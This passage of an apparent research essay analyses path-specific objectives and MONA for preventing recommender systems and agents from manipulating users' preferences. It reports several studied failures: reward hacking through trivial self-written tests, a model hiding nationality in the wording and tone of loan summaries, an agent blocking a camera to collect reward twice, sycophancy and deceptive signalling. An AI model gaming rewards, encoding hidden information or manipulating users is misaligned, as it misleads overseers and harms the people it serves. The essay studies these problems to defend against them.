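| The user's original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes the user would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized recommender scored well only against the tastes it had helped to create. The penalty lowered that score by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. The last row is close to a path-specific objective with a policy baseline, since it scores the recommendations against tastes they did not influence.

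The two approaches differ most clearly when something other than the agent changes the delicate state. Suppose a friend starts taking a user to jazz concerts, and the user comes to like jazz. A recommender penalized for any departure from the user's original tastes can reduce its penalty by hiding jazz until the interest fades. The penalty therefore gives it an incentive to control the user's tastes by reversing changes it didn't cause. A path-specific recommender gains nothing by discouraging the interest. The designer can reduce the problem by instead penalizing departures from the tastes the user would have developed without the recommender, but that requires the same kind of estimate as a policy baseline.

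A penalty works better than a path-specific objective when serving users well also changes the delicate state. In the version of Holtman's panda example where new users click on panda posts with probability 0.6, a path-specific agent shows pandas and changes the users' opinions as a side effect. For an agent that maximizes actual clicks, pandas yield an expected 0.6 × 5 = 3 clicks and cats yield 0.97. If the agent also loses 4 clicks for each user whose opinion changes, the value of pandas falls to 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6, and it shows cats. But with a penalty of 3, pandas are worth 1.2 and the agent still shows them. So the designer has to decide how heavily to penalize a changed opinion, which is the kind of judgment that path-specific objectives are meant to avoid.

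### Optimizing one step at a time

MONA, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), cuts more paths than a path-specific objective does. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through a series of steps that wouldn't be enough individually.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $i$ to maximize the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. MONA drops the second part and replaces it with an overseer's judgment:

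$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \left( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right).$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that when a MONA agent takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive over the state $s_i$ that the action directly affects and over the two current rewards, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. It has no control incentive over later states or later rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one over all of them. The proof uses the same graphical criterion as the path-specific objective. Later rewards are not utility nodes for the current decision, so no path to utility passes through later states.

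MONA would remove a recommender's incentive to change users' future tastes, along with its incentive to bring them back the next day. The designer no longer has to decide which parts of the state are delicate, but needs an overseer who can judge what is good in the long run.

The MONA paper cites the 2022 paper, which has the same first author, only as related research on incentives, and it doesn't present MONA as a path-specific objective. But it describes the content recommender from *Agent Incentives* as a special case of MONA with the environment's reward removed. The 2022 paper interprets the same recommender as a path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline.

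### The test-writing experiment

In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems by writing ten tests for each, then writing code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems to show improvement.

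Ordinary training and MONA used the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. Suppose that simple and thorough tests both earn 0.1, and that the code then earns 1 for passing all the simple tests or 0.5 for passing half of the thorough ones. Ordinary training reinforces the choice of tests with the total reward, which is 1.1 for simple tests and 0.6 for thorough ones, so it favors simple tests. MONA reinforces that choice with only the 0.1 that either kind of test earns, so it favors neither.

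The experiment used ten training runs per method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then code that did little more than pass them. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on 10 to 20 held-out tests per problem. The MONA model kept writing varied tests. The test-writing score did not favor thorough tests over simple ones, so MONA probably preserved this habit here rather than teaching it.

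In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the wording of the summary, while MONA reached about 70% accuracy without using nationality. But when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the actual result of passing each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, the model went back to encoding nationality, this time in the summary's tone. The forbidden incentive can therefore return if approval depends on the action's actual effects. Approval mustn't depend on them, much as the imputed delicate state in a path-specific objective mustn't depend on the agent's action.

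Real overseers will be imperfect, so *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests learned classifiers in place of a perfect overseer. It uses a small grid world from the MONA paper, where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and to the intended behavior in 99.9%. Heath's best learned overseer also produced no cheating, but only 11.9% intended behavior. Heath's results mostly come from single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely manages the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

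Even with a good overseer, MONA leaves the agent an incentive to win approval by any means available within a single step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), in the blog post *MONA*, report that their model sometimes wrote code with a separate branch for each test. This was a poor strategy only because the designers had included a penalty on long code. The agent also has an incentive to make the overseer think an action is better than it is. For a chatbot, one reply is a natural step, so MONA does nothing to prevent sycophancy, where the model wins approval by telling users what they already believe. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but this may not prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply can be very short.

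## When removing the incentive does not remove the influence

A path-specific objective takes away an agent's reason to change its users' tastes. The argument that those tastes are then safe has four premises:

1. The objective gives the agent no incentive to control the delicate state.
2. The agent that comes out of training behaves as the objective implies.
3. The delicate state is stable, so side effects are unlikely to harm it.
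4. The baseline is an acceptable standard for scoring the agent's actions.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the first premise for any delicate MDP, provided the designer's graph is correct. They acknowledge that stability is a further assumption, and their recommender experiment violates it.

### Tastes drift even under random recommendations

The experiment uses a simulation built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws some users, favoring types that are loyal to the platform, and a small neural network picks an article for each. The chance of a click depends on how much that type of user likes that type of article. A click gives the network a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become slightly more interested in the type of article the network shows them, whether or not they click.

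Twenty of these environments run side by side, and the networks that serve them learn in two ways. Gradient descent adjusts each network to make better recommendations, and every 10 steps a second process replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. The second process creates the incentive to change users' tastes, because a network with more predictable users gets more clicks and is more likely to survive. Farquhar and colleagues therefore changed the score that decides which networks survive, computing it as if users' preferences had followed a baseline.

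They tried all three kinds of baseline. The fixed baseline used the preferences users had at the start of the run. The policy baseline used the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each type of user comes to like its favorite type of article slightly more at every step.

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy barely fell. Users' loyalty, which the researchers had classed as robust, changed about as fast as under ordinary training, as they intended. The extra computation increased training time by less than 15%.

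But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even under completely random recommendations, which can't serve any goal. Accurate recommendations add to the drift because they repeat the same topics. Suppose each article adds one point to a user's interest in its topic. Over ten articles, a recommender that chooses at random among ten topics adds about one point to each. One that has correctly learned that the user likes jazz adds all ten points to jazz. It shows jazz because the user wants jazz now, and a path-specific objective doesn't remove that reason.

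The same mechanism explains the results of context swapping, the remedy Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed. Context swapping moves each network to a different environment at every step, so a network that changes its users' tastes usually doesn't receive the extra clicks. Because the networks eventually return to the same users, swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

Early in the experiment, context swapping seemed to work well. Constantly switching the networks to new users slowed their learning, and their poor recommendations caused less drift in preferences. But the variety of users also acted as regularization, keeping the networks from fitting one group too closely. This made their recommendations more accurate, and by the end preferences drifted more.

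The simulation has drift built into it, so it can't show how unstable real people's tastes are. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for things designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward. But they suggest that even political views, which they suppose to be fairly stable, might not be, because the content that most interests someone with a particular worldview might also radicalize them. A recommender optimized only for today's clicks would then radicalize its users anyway.

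### When one variable stands in for another

Farquhar and colleagues relate such cases to a problem that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman identified in 2021. The problem arises when the delicate variable and another variable have mutual information, meaning that the value of one is evidence about the value of the other.

Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that sells weapons. An algorithm chooses each new player's first opponent. If it chooses a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon, the player loses, credits the weapon for the opponent's win and buys one. To prevent this, the designer treats the player's opinion of the weapons as delicate and scores each match as if that opinion had stayed the same.

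This works if the algorithm is choosing between an opponent with a longsword and one with a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns from either match that swords are useful. With the player's opinion held at its original value, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashier sword.

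If an equally expensive mace replaces the flashy sword, a player who loses to the mace also starts to learn how to use one, so the player learns different things from the two matches. The prices below are made up.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's opinion afterward | What the player learns to use | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | The two weapons are equally good | Longsword | Longsword, for 5 |
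| Mace | The mace is better | Mace | Mace, for 20 |

To score the second match, the algorithm has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace while still thinking the two weapons equally good. The data contain no such player. The algorithm predicts 5 if it has learned that purchases follow opinion, and 20 if it has learned that they follow knowledge. Both models fit the data perfectly, but under the second one, holding the player's opinion fixed makes no difference, so the algorithm keeps choosing opponents with maces.

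More data may not help much, because players who learn to use the mace without changing their opinion could be unusual in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then choose opponents for everyone based on the artist's behavior.

Everitt agreed that an agent can influence a variable even when it has no control incentive over it. He replied that control incentives identify the agent's instrumental goals, and that side effects are still possible, especially on variables correlated with the reward. He and his colleagues had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. The response was that the problem is worse than ordinary side effects, because the agent can learn to act exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt granted that this objection might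 have some merit.

Everitt is right about the definition, but the distinction won't matter much to a player who has bought a mace. The fix depends on what actually drives purchases. If opinion drives them, the algorithm has learned a false model, and better estimates or an accurate simulator would correct it. If knowledge drives them, the model is true and the algorithm is using a path the designer allowed, while the player's opinion changes as a side effect. The designer could then class knowledge as delicate too. But teaching players the game is also part of what a good matchmaker does, and each variable the designer classes as delicate leaves the agent with fewer ways to do its job.

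Carey's later notion of an impact incentive also counts side effects. Relative to a baseline policy $\pi'$, an agent has an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$E[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})] > c$$

for some setting of the random noise. Here $\delta$ measures the distance between the value of $W$ under the optimal policy and its value under the baseline, and $c$ is a threshold. In other words, the agent can't do its job optimally without moving $W$.

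The graphical test for an impact incentive is easier to meet than the one for an instrumental control incentive. A single-decision diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if the decision has directed paths to both $W$ and a utility node. The path to utility doesn't have to pass through $W$. In the four-node recommender, the feed affects the user's tastes and also affects clicks through the number of visits. Removing the path through tastes from the score leaves both effects in place, so an impact incentive on tastes remains possible.

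Carey concludes that the right method depends on the concern. If the concern is that the recommender itself will manipulate users, a path-specific objective is suitable, and it leaves users free to discover new interests. But the designer may want the recommender to counteract politically motivated creators who may be using the platform to push people toward extremism. In that case Carey recommends a penalty on change, because a recommender that is indifferent to its users' politics has no incentive to protect them.

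### Whose preferences the baseline freezes

Even if users' preferences were stable, the designer would still have to decide which ones to score by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person's reward function can change over time and the AI system can influence it.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out opposed to them, and each one he sees scores −100 under his original preferences. But seeing one turns him into a believer, and under a believer's preferences the next one scores +100. If the system does nothing for a step, Bob returns to his original views.

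A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two steps. Over ten steps, it earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Freezing Bob's preferences prevents this if he starts out opposed, because every conspiracy theory then scores −100. But freezing keeps whatever preferences he has at the start, however he came to have them. If he is already a believer, every conspiracy theory scores +100, and the system keeps showing them to him.

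It also matters whether the designer freezes Bob's preferences afresh at each decision or scores everything by the preferences he had at the beginning. A path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline normally freezes them afresh. Carroll and colleagues analyze scoring by the initial preferences and call the result "reward lock-in". The two methods give different results when something other than the agent changes Bob's mind. If a friend talks him out of his beliefs for good, only the first method uses his new preferences for later decisions.

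| Preferences used for scoring | Bob starts out opposed | Bob starts out a believer | A friend talks Bob out of his beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's actual preferences at each step | Converts him | Keeps him a believer | Tries to convert him again |
| Current preferences, frozen afresh at each decision | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a believer | Stops |
| First preferences, used forever | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a believer | Carries on regardless |

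Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic example of lock-in. A designer builds a therapy chatbot around what a user, Charlie, approves of today, which includes some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. The fixed baseline in the recommender experiment was also a case of lock-in, since it scored the whole run by users' starting preferences.

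Bob recovers whenever the system does nothing, so a policy baseline might solve the problem, depending on when the designer restarts the simulation. If Bob is a believer and the designer restarts from his actual state at each decision, the next conspiracy theory still scores +100, because he is already a believer when he sees it and the baseline affects only the scores of later ones. Seeing it keeps him a believer, so the same calculation applies at the next step.

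If the designer instead simulates inaction once, from the beginning, the simulated Bob has recovered by the second step and every later conspiracy theory scores −100. But this version loses the barging agent's flexibility, because the system won't respond if the real Bob changes his mind for reasons the simulation doesn't include.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could also describe a case where the influence seems desirable, such as a person who dreads exercise but is glad of it once they have the habit. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so if it favors Bob's original preferences, it also favors the other person's dread of exercise. Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment for people whose preferences change and found that each one either rewards influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that in many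 settings the only optimal behavior is to do nothing.

They suspect that no single definition of optimal behavior will work, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one. It seems reasonable to ask only that a baseline be acceptable too. A designer can defend a particular baseline for a particular product, but can't expect to derive it from the mathematics.

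### What indifference costs

The loss from using a path-specific objective can be greater than the lost clicks in the panda example. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested the method in two small signaling games, where one player sends a message to another who knows less. The method stopped the deception in both games, but in the second it left the agent with nothing to learn.

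Removing the incentive can leave the influence in place whenever the agent's action affects its reward only through the delicate state. For example, a car seller knows whether a car is sound and can influence the buyer only by talking. If the designer treats the buyer's belief as delicate and holds it at a default value, every statement leads to the same sale. Lying and telling the truth then earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor honesty.

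Shutdown raises a similar problem. Carey considers agents that ignore their effect on a human's instruction, as in Taylor's button game. Such an agent has reason to be ready for either instruction, which is an improvement on earlier proposals. But it has no incentive to keep the human properly informed. If a warning could affect the agent's reward only by changing what the human decides, the agent has no reason to give it, because the designer removed that path from its objective.

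### From a diagram to real users

The proof relies on a causal graph that somebody has to draw. Farquhar and colleagues admit that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. Carey is more hopeful about the parts that designers build themselves, because the causal structure often follows from their design choices, but this does not help with a user's mind, which designers do not build.

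Whether an incentive appears can also depend on how the analyst describes the agent, as Carey shows with an example from Paul Christiano. A Q-learner learns to estimate the reward each action will lead to, then picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an action affects the reward by changing the next state of the world. If the analyst treats the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, it can have an instrumental control incentive over that state. If the analyst treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the change becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears from the diagram. The physical system is the same, and any harm it does may be just as finely tuned to the reward. So a diagram without the incentive is weak reassurance unless there are good grounds for drawing it that way.

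Designers also have to observe the delicate state, at least in part, but a platform records clicks rather than beliefs. Carey notes that 2022 work by Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offers a partial answer, a method that under certain assumptions infers a user's hidden preferences from gradual shifts in their behavior over many interactions. For a new user, a platform would have to rely heavily on data from other people, and its recommendations have already shaped many of those people's tastes.

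Deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice, as Farquhar and colleagues recognize. Even loyalty, which they class as robust, is debatable, because the number of return visits also rises when people feel unable to stop. The experiment left loyalty free to change, so the same setup on a real platform would not stop the recommender from encouraging compulsive use.

The argument also assumes that a trained agent behaves as its objective implies. An instrumental control incentive is a property of optimal policies, and training may not find an optimal policy. A language model may also already have a habit of flattering people before the designer applies a path-specific objective. The objective doesn't reward flattery's effect on users' beliefs, but it doesn't penalize the habit either, so the habit may survive unless it lowers the score in some other way. MONA seems to have preserved its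 model's habit of writing varied tests in the same way.

An agent might also learn a broader aim than its designer intended. If a recommender trains only where it has little power over its users' tastes, it would behave much the same whether it aimed to get clicks by any means or only from users as they are. Its scores wouldn't show which aim it had learned, and the difference might appear only once it had real people to influence. The networks in the recommender experiment had a single layer of 100 units, so we can infer little from their behavior about what a large model would learn from the same objective.
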